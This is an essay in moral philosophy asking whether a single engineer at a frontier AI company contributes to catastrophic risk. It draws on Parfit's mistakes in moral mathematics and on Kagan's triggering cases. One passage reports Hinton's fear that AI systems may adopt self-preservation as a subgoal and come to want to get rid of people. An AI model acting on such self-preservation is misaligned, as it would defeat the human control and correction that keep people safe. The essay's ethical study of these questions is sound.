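# Does One AI Researcher Make a Difference? Individual Contribution, Overdetermination and Complicity in the AI Race

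## What does it mean to say that one AI researcher makes no difference?

Thousands of people build the most capable AI systems, and some of them believe that the competition between their employers could end in catastrophe. Such a person might reason that the competition would go on just the same without them, so they do nothing wrong by taking part. Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning for decades, mostly using the examples of voting, eating meat and burning fuel. They call a harm collective when many people's acts together produce it, although no single act seems to make it worse.

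The best-known person to apply this reasoning to AI is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he regretted his life's work. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash 2023) quotes him as consoling himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." In December 2025, the publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao asked him whether he regretted helping to bring humanity into danger, and he gave a fuller version of this answer. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao 2025) reports him saying that things would have been delayed a lot without Newton or Einstein, but that without him "things might have been delayed a week or two." He said he did not feel very guilty because many others were working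 on similar ideas.

Even a week or two is a difference, though. An act's counterfactual difference is the gap between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened if they had not, and Hinton's later remark gives an estimate of his. If AI does eventually kill everyone, and his absence would have delayed everything by two weeks, then eight billion people would have lived two weeks longer without his work, or about 300 million years of life in total. This figure leaves out the benefits of AI, which would also have been delayed. Two weeks is negligible in the history of a technology, but its effect may still be large compared with anything else one person does.

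There is also some reason to doubt the estimate. Hinton told Zhao in the same conversation that perhaps a hundred people in the world worked on ideas like his 20 or 40 years ago, compared with hundreds of thousands now. It isn't obvious that a field of a hundred people would fill a gap within a fortnight. These numbers better support the claim that someone else would soon do the same work when it is made about an engineer who joins the field today than when it is made about Hinton.

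### An engineer on a training team

That engineer, whom we'll call Mira, works on a model-training team at a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable AI models. Her employer and its rivals have a total of 10,000 technical staff, whose combined work adds 5 percentage points to the chance that all 8 billion people die. Mira has read the warnings and believes them.

These numbers are stipulated for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. Good estimates may not exist. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports Hinton's view that the risk of losing control is significant and that experts are guessing at the odds.

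Philosophers and economists weigh a risk like this one by its expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability. An added probability of 0.05 that eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths. This figure measures how much weight the added risk deserves compared with other possible outcomes, though there is no possible future in which exactly 400 million people die of this.

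The 5 points of added risk belong to all 10,000 staff together. Dividing them by 10,000 would give an average share, which is not a counterfactual difference. Mira's counterfactual difference is nil if the other 9,999 would add the same 5 points without her. If her resignation would lower the risk even slightly, her difference could amount to many lives in expectation, because 8 billion are at stake. Whether it would lower the risk is deliberately left open in the stipulation, since that is what the argument is about.

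The example makes a large assumption, that the race between these companies is harmful on balance. Hinton fears it because useful AI agents must be able to set their own subgoals, and staying in existence is a subgoal of almost any goal. He concludes that AI might come to want to get rid of people even if no bad actor is involved (Ma 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). By November 2026 he was saying that humans might turn out to have been better off never developing the technology (Booth 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). Some people inside the companies share the fear, including Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier company Anthropic and has warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity (Kennedy 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

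Others in the industry reject the assumption. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's predictions. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, was optimistic in the 2023 interview that Prakash cites. He said that people learned to harness fire despite its dangers, and that he expects them to do the same with AI. A person can also accept that the danger is real but judge that new medicines and greater wealth are worth it. If Pichai is right, Mira's problem doesn't arise, because she isn't contributing to a harm. Hinton told Zhao that people who are very confident of either a good or a bad ending are "crazy". The rest of this discussion therefore concerns what Mira should think if the race is as bad as she believes.

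### The argument in steps

Climate ethics has a close relative of Mira's defence. Chellappah, in *Collective Action and Climate Change*, gives it as a common reply to activists: my own emissions make no difference to the harms of climate change, so I have no moral reason to reduce them. With Mira's work in place of the emissions, the argument runs like this:

1. If Mira stops working on frontier models, the outcome will be no better than if she carries on.
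2. Mira has a moral reason to stop only if stopping would make the outcome better.
3. So Mira has no moral reason to stop.

This is the inefficacy argument. It is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. There is reason to resist the conclusion, because Mira's colleagues can make the same argument, except perhaps a chief executive, who would have trouble defending premise 1. If nearly all of the 10,000 are entitled to the conclusion, then it is permissible for nearly all of them to carry on, even though together they add 5 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies.

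The objections to Premise 2 are more philosophical. One ground for rejecting it is causal contribution, which means helping to produce an outcome, whether or not the outcome depended on you. Another is complicity, which means moral involvement in a wrong that others commit or that a group commits together. A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery even if the robbers could have escaped on foot. If Mira has reason not to be involved in a wrong of this kind, she can have a reason to stop that doesn't depend on preventing anything. The question is then whether taking part is wrong even when it changes nothing.

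Premise 1 looks like a plain matter of fact. It isn't quite, because people believe it on three different grounds.

### Too small, already enough, or replaceable

Mira might think that her contribution is too small to matter. Andy Matuschak, a designer of software for reading and learning, was worrying in 2023 about whether to build new tools on top of AI models when an acquaintance told him "you're just not that important!" (*Ethics of AI-based invention*, 2023). The acquaintance argued that the field was moving so fast that any acceleration he caused would be imperceptible. Matuschak thought this was basically right about his direct effect, but he then listed indirect ones: young designers who might change careers after seeing his work, imitators, and the investors whom imitators attract. He concluded that these added up to more harm than had seemed obvious, and he set himself a higher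 bar for publishing anything.

His list shows how easily people slip from "my effect is small" to "I have no effect". *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) counts this among several mistakes that make acts seem to have no effect when they do. An effect can be small compared with a huge problem and still be an effect. The harder version of the claim is that Mira has no effect on the final harm, because her work changes a model's capability too little to register. Two later questions test this version. One is whether a small chance of tipping the outcome makes the contribution wrong, as Shelly Kagan argues, and the other is what follows if no single contribution tips the outcome.

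Mira might instead think that the others are already enough. This is a claim of overdetermination, which means that more causes are present than the outcome needs, so it would still happen if any one of them were removed. Nefsky (2023) gives an example in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*. A is going to shoot B whatever anyone else does, and A's bullet will be enough to kill. C shoots B at the same moment, without adding to the pain. B's death does not depend on C's shot, yet few people would say that C had no reason to hold fire. C's contribution is not small either, since C fires a bullet just as A does.

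Nefsky calls cases like this one closed, because the outcome is already settled. In open cases, the outcome still depends on what people do. She thinks the two kinds of case raise separate problems. In an open case, the problem is to explain why each person should help avert a harm that enough people together could avert. In a closed case, the harm will happen anyway, so the problem is to explain why anyone should mind being one of its causes.

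Chappell (2020) argues in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* that closed cases leave little to explain. If everyone else is certain to bring about the harm whatever I do, refusing to join in is pointless, and a moral theory that permits joining in gives the sensible verdict. On this view, the fault lies with the bad actors. This is a fair reply for one scrupulous person surrounded by villains, but it fits Mira's case much less well, because the 9,999 others may be reasoning as she does. If they all use the defence, no bad actors are left to blame. Chappell himself thinks the serious problem is that a group could cause harm while each member successfully follows the same moral theory. Derek Parfit's work on collective harm is directly relevant to the claim that others are already enough, as is the question of whether someone can contribute to a harm without making a difference to it.

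The remaining reason is the one Hinton gave in 2023, that someone else would do the work. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption and illustrates it with George, a chemist invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George can take a job in chemical weapons research, and if he declines, another scientist will accept. This is the only reason George makes no difference. His work might be the decisive step in making a terrible weapon, so his contribution isn't small, and one chemist does the job in either case, so there aren't too many causes.

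Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work, is rarely all or nothing. If Mira resigns, her company needs time to find a successor, who may be slower than she is or may leave a gap in a rival's training team. How much slack and replacement reduce one researcher's effect therefore depends partly on hiring. Whether it is better for a careful person to hold a post than a careless one is a separate question, and frontier AI companies have an obvious interest in the answer.

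One of the three grounds can apply to a researcher when another does not. If Mira is brilliant, her work is not too small to matter, but her employer may still find someone as good. If nobody could replace her, the other staff might still be enough to bring about the full 5 points. It is also awkward to claim both that Mira would be replaced and that her work is too small to matter, since a company that hurries to fill her post presumably thinks the work matters, at least to the company. Venkatesh thinks that Aaron Maltais and Elizabeth Cripps, two writers on climate ethics, failed to separate tiny effects from pre-emption and described both as overdetermination, and that the philosopher John Broome misread and dismissed their arguments as a result.

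### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

Hinton called his reasoning an excuse, but philosophers usually use the word more narrowly. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, separates judging that an act is wrong from judging that the person who did it is to blame. On her account, an act is wrong if the agent cannot justify it to the people it harms, but whether it is fair to blame the agent also depends on their circumstances and psychology. A parent who steals to pay for a sick child's treatment still acts wrongly, but is less blameworthy than someone who steals for fun. Similarly, a child soldier who kills civilians acts wrongly but is less blameworthy than an adult who does the same.

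Kelly argues here against Peter Strawson and R. Jay Wallace, who hold that an excuse shows the agent bore no ill will and so did no real wrong after all. Her examples are hard to fit into that view because the child soldier, for example, means to kill.

By this standard the inefficacy argument is not an excuse, because if Mira has no moral reason to stop, as it concludes, there is nothing to excuse. The distinction matters more if the argument fails. Mira could then be acting wrongly but deserve little blame, for instance because she had accepted a bad argument in good faith, or because her family could not manage without her salary.

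Hinton does have a different excuse, in the narrower sense. TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025) reports that he distinguished guilty regret, for something you knew was wrong when you did it, from regret in hindsight, and said he felt only the second. While he was helping to develop AI, he thought it would be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks". He said he would do the same again with the same knowledge.

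Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of ignorance excuses a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a strict view on which people are to blame only if they believed the act was wrong when they did it, or if their ignorance resulted from an earlier act they believed was wrong. On that view, Hinton is not to blame unless he once knowingly avoided finding out. Others hold that people can be to blame if they were able to realise the act was wrong, even if they didn't. On their view, whether Hinton is to blame depends on how visible the risks were to someone in his position when he did the work.

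Mira can't use this defence. She believes the AI race might kill everyone and works in it anyway, so her defence has to depend almost entirely on the claim that she makes no difference.

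## Which errors did Parfit find in this reasoning, and which of his answers did he withdraw?

Mira's defence rests on moral arithmetic, which means working out what one person's acts add to the good or harm that many people do together. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) listed five mistakes he thought people often make in this arithmetic and proposed a correction for each. Four years later he decided that one of the corrections was itself a mistake. That correction bears most directly on someone whose colleagues are already enough to cause the harm.

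### Dividing the total into shares

The first mistake is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of whatever the group brings about. In Parfit's example, a hundred miners are trapped in a shaft of a flooded mine, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform to weigh down its levers. Four people are ready to do this. You could join them as a fifth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you join, your share of the rescue is 100 divided by 5, or 20 lives, which is more than 10, so on the share view you should join. But the four would have saved the miners without you, so your joining saves no one and the ten other people die.

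Now suppose you are one of only four people who can reach the platform, and you could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is 25 lives, so on the share view you should leave. If you do, all the miners die, and 50 more people die in total than if you had stayed.

Parfit tries to repair the view by adding to your share any gains you cause in other people's shares and subtracting any losses. In the first case, joining cuts the other four rescuers' shares from 25 lives each to 20, and their combined loss of 20 cancels your own share of 20. In the second, joining raises the other three rescuers' shares from 0 to 25 each, which together with your own 25 makes 100. These answers are right, but the repair abandons the idea of a share, since each of the four rescuers now counts as saving all hundred miners. The adjusted total is your counterfactual difference. Parfit concludes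 that, for moral purposes, an act harms people only if they suffer more harm than they would have if the agent had acted otherwise.

Mira's average share comes to 40,000 expected deaths. A critic can't blame her on the basis of that number, and she can't excuse herself by saying it is a small fraction of the total. Under Parfit's test, having a ready substitute counts in a person's favor. Parfit thinks that a rescuer who can save either one person's life or another person's arm should save the arm when he knows that someone else will certainly save the life if he doesn't.

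Shares may still be a sensible way to divide compensation after a harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, describes a Michigan lawsuit over the synthetic hormone DES, in which nobody could trace a particular victim's injury to a particular manufacturer. The court charged each company according to its share of the state's market. Mira, however, is deciding what to do rather than how to divide compensation.

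### Two gunmen

X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. He would have died even if one of them had not fired, so by Parfit's own test neither of them harms him. Someone who thinks that only the effects of a single act can make it wrong has to say that neither gunman did anything wrong. Parfit found this absurd. In 1984 he answered that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm somebody.

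He then needed a rule for who belongs to the set. If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit excludes Astaire by defining the people who together cause a harm as the smallest group such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened.

Two poisoning cases illustrate the rule. In the first, X gives a man a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. The man would have lived only if both had acted differently, so both belong to the group and both act wrongly. In the second, Y can save a bystander's life only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man, and Y does it because the man is about to die anyway. Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him, so the smallest group is X alone, and Y does nothing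 wrong.

Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, explains that these cases differ in whether the killer would have gone ahead anyway. Mira could compare herself to the Y who saves a bystander if she works on frontier models only because others have already settled the outcome, and if her work does some good. The comparison fails if she would do the job regardless because she likes the work and the pay.

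The rule is harder to apply with larger numbers. If five people stand on the platform when four are enough, together they save the miners, but the lift fails if any two step off, so any two form a smallest group. There are ten such pairs and no reason to prefer any one. The same could be true of the AI companies on a much larger scale. If 6,000 of the 10,000 staff were enough to add the full 5 points, any 4,001 would form a smallest group, and Mira and everyone else would each belong to an enormous number of these groups. Parfit saw this problem and said the rule needed a further clause. Still, if his 1984 answer is roughly right, Mira cannot clear herself by showing that the other 9,999 are enough, because X can show the same about Y.

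### Small chances and small effects

People also tend to treat a very small chance as no chance at all. Parfit's example is an American presidential election. He used an estimate that a voter in a large marginal state had about one chance in a hundred million of deciding the result. There were then about 200 million Americans, so the expected total benefit of a vote for the better candidate was about twice the benefit that candidate's victory would bring to the average American. An altruist therefore had reason to vote if that average benefit was more than half the burden of voting.

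Parfit adds that a nuclear engineer can reasonably worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even if it may be silly to worry about the same chance of killing one. If every component in every reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on a given day, engineers who ignore chances of that size will fairly soon have a disaster.

In Mira's case, suppose her resignation has a one in a hundred million chance of removing the full 5 points of added risk. Since that added risk amounts to 400 million expected deaths, resigning would save four lives in expectation. The engineers' other problem also applies to her colleagues, since 10,000 people who each dismiss an independent one-in-a-million risk together run a risk of about one in a hundred. Parfit went further and said that no chance is too small to count when the stakes are high enough. That claim is more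 contentious, but Mira's critic doesn't need it, because a chance of one in a hundred million is no smaller than the voter's.

This shows only that a tiny chance can still matter, not that Mira has such a chance.

Parfit treats small effects that are certain to happen in the same way. He describes commuters who could take the bus but drive instead. Each driver saves some time and delays, say, a thousand other people by two seconds. The delay is trivial to each of them, but together they lose more than half an hour, much more than the driver saves. If most people dismiss such effects, everyone spends a long time in traffic every day. In his story about a lake, fishermen who think this way end up unable to feed their children, although none of them does anything he believes to be wrong.

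Chappell sets out a later argument of Parfit's against the reply that trivial losses never add up to a serious one. It starts from the principle that giving one person an extra year of life is better than giving any number of other people an extra minute each. If a community of just over a million people applied this principle once for each member, everyone would gain a year. If they gave the minute to everybody else each time instead, everyone would gain two years, since a year is about half a million minutes. Chappell points out that the argument carries over to a single choice only if one extra minute is worth as much on its own as it is among a million others, which might not be true of a minute on someone's deathbed.

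Mira has to consider this even if she is certain the catastrophe is coming. If her work brought it forward by one second, nobody would miss that second, but eight billion people would together lose about 250 years of life, or roughly three lifetimes.

### Effects that nobody notices

The last of the five mistakes is the belief that an act cannot be wrong because of its effects on people if none of them could ever notice a difference. In Parfit's first example, which is about a benefit, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert with agonising thirst, and a thousand altruists have a pint of water each. The altruists can pour their pints into a cart that will be driven to the men, who will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. A hundred altruists have already poured, so every man will get at least a tenth of a pint, and Parfit assumes that beyond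 this point a man can't feel the difference that another thousandth makes. Each of the remaining 900 altruists could then argue that pouring would help nobody. If they all acted on that argument, the men would get a tenth of what they could have had.

There is a philosophical puzzle underneath, and Parfit lays it out with two assumptions:

1. A person's pain cannot get better or worse unless the person could notice the change.
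2. If a pain is at least as bad as a second pain, and the second is at least as bad as a third, then the first is at least as bad as the third.

If the water in the cart increases from 100 pints to 101, nobody notices, so by the first assumption each man's thirst is at least as bad as before. The same holds from 101 to 102, and so on up to 1,000. By the second assumption, a man who has drunk a whole pint is then in at least as much pain as if he had drunk a tenth of one. This is absurd, so one of the assumptions must be false. Parfit gave up the first. He thought that people can make small mistakes about how bad their own pain is, as they do about other experiences. He also pointed out that giving up the second wouldn't help the altruists, because they would then have to admit that acts that each make no difference to anyone's pain can together make a large difference.

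Chappell defends Parfit's choice with an argument that Kagan also makes about the best-known case of this kind, in which a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turned the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No victim could feel a single turn, but a thousand turns left them in severe pain. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Chappell argues that the first and last states in the series plainly feel different, so at least one pair of neighbouring states must feel different too, whether or not the victim can tell. And since each press accounts on average for a thousandth of the pain of a thousand people, it can be expected to cause as much pain as fully torturing one person.

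In 1984 Parfit had two explanations of why these torturers act wrongly. The first was that each adds a little to the pain of a thousand people, which amounts to a great deal of pain. The second was that each belongs to a group that together inflicts the pain. He tended to believe the first but preferred to rely on the second, because of a case in which only one torturer comes to work. His victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns would produce, and he presses the button once. Parfit was inclined to think this torturer acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed. If they are right, the effect of one press on the victims can't explain why it is wrong for all thousand torturers to press, since each press has the same effect in both cases.

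Mira's case differs from the torturers' because death is a noticeable harm. Her work is more like a case Parfit set aside, in which a small dose of radiation causes a fatal cancer years later and only the cause goes unnoticed. Nobody can notice her effect on a model's capability, but that effect matters morally only through what the model goes on to do. The torturers' case shows that she can't defend her contribution on the grounds that nobody would notice it. It doesn't establish that her contribution makes anyone worse off, in the way that the extra pint makes the thirsty men better off if Parfit is right about pain.

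### The draft of 1988

Parfit (1988) reversed part of this in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished paper dated 29 March, much of which he marked as very rough. He had earlier accused others of ignoring the effects of what people do together, but wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that we never need to appeal to those effects, because the effects of single acts are enough.

The change depends on a distinction between two senses of "right". An act is objectively right if it is what you ought to do if you knew all the morally relevant facts. It is subjectively right if it is what you ought to do given what you have reason to believe at the time. Another mining accident shows how far apart these can be. Ten miners are in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and there is time to close only one floodgate:

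| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | Ten live | All die |
| Close gate 2 | All die | Ten live |
| Close gate 3 | Nine live | Nine live |

You ought to close gate 3, because that will certainly save nine people, while closing either of the others would save five on average. Yet you know that closing gate 3 is objectively wrong, because someone who knew where the men were could save all ten. Parfit concluded that people deciding what to do should aim at what is subjectively right, and that blame should also depend on subjective wrongness. On this view, consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, should choose the act with the highest expected value. Parfit's subjective rightness depends on what you have reason to believe, which may differ from what you do believe, so Mira can't escape blame just by persuading herself that she is superfluous.

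Parfit used this distinction to revise his answer about the gunmen. He now said that in the objective sense they acted wrongly together, but neither acted wrongly individually, since the man would have died whatever either of them did. These claims are consistent because a group can have a property that its members lack, just as people who are each weak can be strong together.

Whether either gunman acted wrongly in the ordinary, subjective sense depends on what he had reason to believe. If the two men fired at the same time by coincidence, each had reason to think that his own shot would decide whether the victim died, so each acted wrongly and is as much to blame as a successful murderer. If each knew that the other was about to fire, he also knew that his own shot would make no difference, so there is no consequentialist objection to his firing. But people rarely know this by accident.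 Suppose that the men had agreed to shoot, and that neither would have done so without the other's agreement. The death was not yet guaranteed when they agreed, and by agreeing each made it likely that the other would shoot. Each therefore acted wrongly in making the agreement, whatever we think of the shooting itself.

This thought is uncomfortable for Mira because it directs attention away from the day she considers resigning. Her company might have been different if she had never joined, even if it would carry on unchanged after she left now. Two good colleagues might have come because she was there, or a manager might have started a project because she agreed to lead part of it. Those decisions were still open when she decided to join, and her counterfactual difference includes her effect on them.

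Parfit also considered cases with no agreement, such as pollution so severe that more of it does no further harm. If I alone stop polluting, nothing improves, but nothing gets worse either, and things do improve if enough others also stop. So if there is the slightest chance that they will, and stopping has no downside, a consequentialist ought to stop. If Mira resigned, she would lose her salary and her colleagues would perhaps lose a careful engineer, so she has to weigh those losses against the chance. Parfit noted that even a small downside changes the structure of the problem in this way. If there were no chance that enough others would stop, he thought we would have to ask about people's motives, some of which might deserve blame and others not.

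### The full cart

The water-cart example shows most clearly what Parfit gave up and what he kept. Suppose the cart holds a thousand pints and is already full when you arrive with your pint. If you pour it in, a pint runs down the drain. In both 1984 and 1988, Parfit said you have no reason to pour.

His earlier theory made this oddly hard to explain. Once you have poured, the men would have drunk just as much without any one of the other altruists' pints, because yours would have filled the gap. You are then in the same position as the others, so you count as one of the people who together help the wounded. Parfit therefore added that people have no moral reason to join a group that they believe is, or would be if they joined, too large, meaning that some member could leave without reducing the benefit. He stated this only for groups that do good. The equivalent for harmful groups would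 be that nobody has a moral reason to stay out of a group that is already large enough to do all the harm. Parfit could not have accepted that in 1984 without excusing two gunmen who each know that the other will fire.

The later account is much simpler. You have a reason to add your pint if the cart has room, because it gives a thousand men an extra drop each, but not if the cart is full, because then it has no effect. Parfit added that many real cases lie in between. Each further act may do a little less than the one before, until more acts do nothing. Your reason to act then depends on the effect of one more act at the point already reached, not on the average effect of everyone's acts. For Mira, the question is whether AI development is more like a cart with room or a full one.

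Parfit also came to think that the appeal to groups depends on the appeal to single acts. To say who belongs to the group that helps the wounded, we have to leave out people whose water ran down the drain, which requires knowing which single acts had effects. He now firmly condemned the lone torturer as well. To remove any professional guilt from the case, he replaced the torturer with a torturer's innocent nephew, who is visiting during a holiday and gets a turn on the machine. The machines are already half primed, by lightning according to the uncle, but perhaps by other torturers. Parfit couldn't see how the cause of the priming could matter to what the nephew does to the victims.

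Parfit allowed that thinking about groups may help people psychologically, since it is hard to feel that a trivial effect on a million strangers is serious. But he preferred a remedy he called a Glover Pair, after the philosopher Jonathan Glover. You compare your act with one in which the same number of people produce the same total effects, but each person affects only one victim or a few. Suppose each of the 10,000 staff brings the catastrophe forward by a second. Everyone on Earth loses 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. The same loss would occur if each member of staff took nearly three hours of life from a different 800,000 people. Parfit held that the acts in the two cases are morally equivalent, although he thought that people who do concentrated harm may show a worse character.

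### Objections to the appeal to groups

Parfit acknowledged in the draft that he owed much to a paper by the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson. Jackson later attacked the 1984 view in print, and the philosopher Ben Eggleston defended it. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation* (Petersson 2004) goes through their exchange.

Jackson's main objection is that the view is out of place in consequentialism. The victim dies whether X holds fire and Y does all the killing, or X shoots and they do it together. Someone who says that X should hold fire therefore cares about who does the killing, which consequentialists are not supposed to care about. Eggleston replied that who does the killing may be irrelevant to how good the outcome is but still relevant to how we judge someone's conduct. In his example, I must either kill one of your parents or let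 you kill both, and killing one is the better conduct. Petersson isn't persuaded by the example, because killing one is better on account of fewer people dying. He does agree with Eggleston that Jackson can't simply assume that consequentialists must judge acts one at a time. They seem right about that, but it only shows that consequentialists can adopt the 1984 view, not that they have a reason to.

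Jackson also argued that Parfit can't treat the two poisonings differently. Y spares the victim a painful death in one and saves a bystander in the other, and a consequentialist shouldn't mind which of them benefits. Eggleston answered that Y's act depends on X's only when Y kills to save the bystander. Petersson adds that nobody benefits when Y merely kills the poisoned man early, but this is doubtful because Parfit wrote that escaping the pain outweighs the lost minutes. Petersson responds more convincingly to another of Jackson's charges, that Parfit must care about fine details such as whether the poison or the bullet got there first. Parfit's rule about the smallest group gives the same verdict on both killers whichever of them causes the death.

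Eggleston (2003) argued in *Does Participation Matter?* that Parfit's chapter is inconsistent. Parfit rejects the share view because it gives people a reason to join a rescue that would succeed without them, so he seems to think that taking part counts for nothing in itself. Yet he condemns the gunmen for taking part in a killing for which neither was individually necessary. Petersson replies that taking part could count for something, but less than a share of the lives saved. You might have a small reason to join the rescuers and a much stronger reason to save the other ten people.

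That removes the contradiction, but Petersson finds a worse problem. By Parfit's own test, a set of acts harms someone only if the person would have been better off without it. But if the pair of shots had not occurred, one of them might still have been fired, and the man would still have died. So it isn't clear that even the pair harms him. Petersson suggests that what makes each shot wrong, if anything does, is that it starts a process that would kill the man if nothing else killed him first. This is a fact about the shot and what it causes, so mere membership of a group carries no weight. *Overdetermination and Obligation* proposes instead that the agents' intentions settle whether they act wrongly in such cases. Both proposals give up Parfit's idea that the effects of the group explain the wrong, which Parfit had already given up himself.

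Jackson's most practical point is close to Parfit's draft. In any realistic version of the story, neither gunman could be completely certain that his shot was unnecessary, and if they had planned the killing together, the planning would have contributed to the death. Petersson accepts this for gunmen but thinks some real people can truthfully say they made no difference. For example, the cod off Newfoundland might have vanished just as fast if any single crew had not fished there.

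### Risk in place of pain

Shrader-Frechette accepts Parfit's conclusion that unnoticed effects can matter morally but objects to his argument for it. She thinks his examples of torturers and thirsty soldiers are poor guides to real cases, in which pain is often not the main issue and nobody knows for certain what an act will cause. She would count an increased risk of harm as itself a harm. A torturer who turns the switch once moves the victim closer to the point where the next turn will hurt. Engineers already reason this way about radiation, and she gives a figure of about 0.0002 cancers per rad, a unit of radiation dose.

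Her approach has the advantage of not requiring anyone to identify all the other acts in the set. She describes how companies and governments exploit the difficulty of identifying them. After American nuclear tests exposed about 400,000 servicemen to fallout, the government denied responsibility, claiming that the many other exposures needed to cause an injury had not taken place. An AI company could make a similar argument about its rivals.

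Parfit replied that Shrader-Frechette had kept the assumption that pain can't change without the person noticing, and would therefore have to deny that "at least as bad as" works like an ordinary comparison. She answered that this comparison is doubtful only for a few words such as "painful" and "red", and not for things that scientists can measure. They are partly talking about different things, because Parfit calls an effect imperceptible if the person affected couldn't notice it, while Shrader-Frechette seems to mean that no instrument could detect it. Her proposal doesn't solve his puzzle about the thirsty men, whose pain still has to lessen somewhere between a tenth of a pint and a whole one. But it suits Mira's case better than his does, because Mira is worried about a probability of death.

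It also doesn't matter if nobody could measure the effect. Petersson reports an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a company alters a chemical and then dumps the waste, raising the rate of a common cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent. That increase is within normal variation, so no survey would reveal it. Without the alteration, the waste would have caused the same number of cases of a very rare cancer, and everyone would have known the source. The dumping is no less wrong when its effect can't be detected.

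### What still counts against Mira's defence

Parfit's corrections about small chances and small effects still hold, and they refute the claim that Mira's contribution is too small to matter. His correction about unnoticed effects also holds, but only in the version he preferred in 1988, in which each act has a real effect of its own. Mira would have to show that her contribution has no effect, or that something good outweighs it.

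Under Parfit's correction of the share view, Mira can't excuse her work by saying that she is only one of 10,000. But the correction also implies that her work harms nobody if someone equally good would replace her at once.

Parfit can no longer be cited for the claim that Mira acts wrongly even if she knows that the others are enough. He held this in 1984 and dropped it in 1988, and I can't see that Eggleston's defence gives a consequentialist reason to go back to it. Anyone who still believes it needs a different ground, such as causal contribution or complicity. But Parfit's change of mind helps Mira less than it seems to. If she were 99.999999 per cent sure that the others were enough, and her leaving would remove the full 5 points if they were not, staying would still mean four more deaths in expectation. Few people are that sure of anything about their employer. It is harder to establish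 how the work of 10,000 people combines, and so whether the chance that her leaving would change the outcome is one in a thousand, one in a hundred million or zero.

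## Does a small chance of tipping the outcome make the contribution wrong?

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) offers a way to estimate the chance that one person's contribution tips the outcome. Kagan argues that when many people's acts add up to a serious harm, each person has some chance of making a large difference to it, and that this chance is normally reason enough not to act. He writes for consequentialists, who have the most to lose from the inefficacy argument. It is harder for them to accept that a theory concerned only with results has no objection to thousands of factory owners whose pollution makes people ill than to accept the common criticism that it would sacrifice an innocent person for the greater good.

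### Answers that Kagan sets aside

A familiar reply to the factory owner is to ask, "What if everyone did that?" Rule consequentialists reply similarly that people should follow whichever rules would have the best results if everyone followed them. Kagan sets both replies aside because an act could be wrong under either reply even if it did no harm, and a consequentialist of his kind judges an act by its own consequences.

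Kagan is more patient with the idea that groups have duties. But if the 10,000 staff together ought to stop, it's unclear what follows for Mira as one member. She might inherit the group's duty, but then she would need to know what to do when it conflicts with her individual duties, for instance if quitting by herself would achieve nothing and cost her family its income. Kagan doesn't claim the problem is unsolvable.

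Like Parfit, Kagan rejects the view that each contributor is responsible for an equal share of the total harm. He also doubts Parfit's claim that a pain can get worse without the victim being able to tell. Kagan thinks some harms may go unnoticed, but that pain is bad because of how it feels. He therefore needs an answer that works even if unnoticed changes in pain don't count.

### The butcher's next order

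Kagan divides collective harms into two kinds. In an imperceptible-difference case, each act changes some underlying quantity too little for anyone to notice, but many such acts together produce a noticeable harm. In a triggering case, most acts change nothing, but an act that reaches a threshold changes a great deal. Overfishing a village lake is probably a triggering case, since the fish population recovers from each extra catch until one catch too many makes it crash.

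Kagan's main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 factory-farmed chickens each time he has sold 25. Out of every 25 purchases, 24 make no difference to any chicken, and the other causes 25 more to suffer. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of making that purchase, so the expected harm is the suffering of one chicken. Kagan assumes this suffering is greater than the customer's enjoyment of eating the chicken.

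A butcher who wants neither empty shelves nor rotting stock has to order roughly as many chickens as he sells. If he reorders after every T sales, whether T is 25 or another number, each customer has a 1 in T chance of affecting T chickens, so the expected effect of a purchase is still one chicken.

The general version supposes that n people act and that one of the acts triggers a total harm of size B. The acts also do some good, of total size g, and each does an equal part of it. The expected value of one act is then:

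(1/n) × (g/n − B) + ((n − 1)/n) × (g/n) = g/n − B/n

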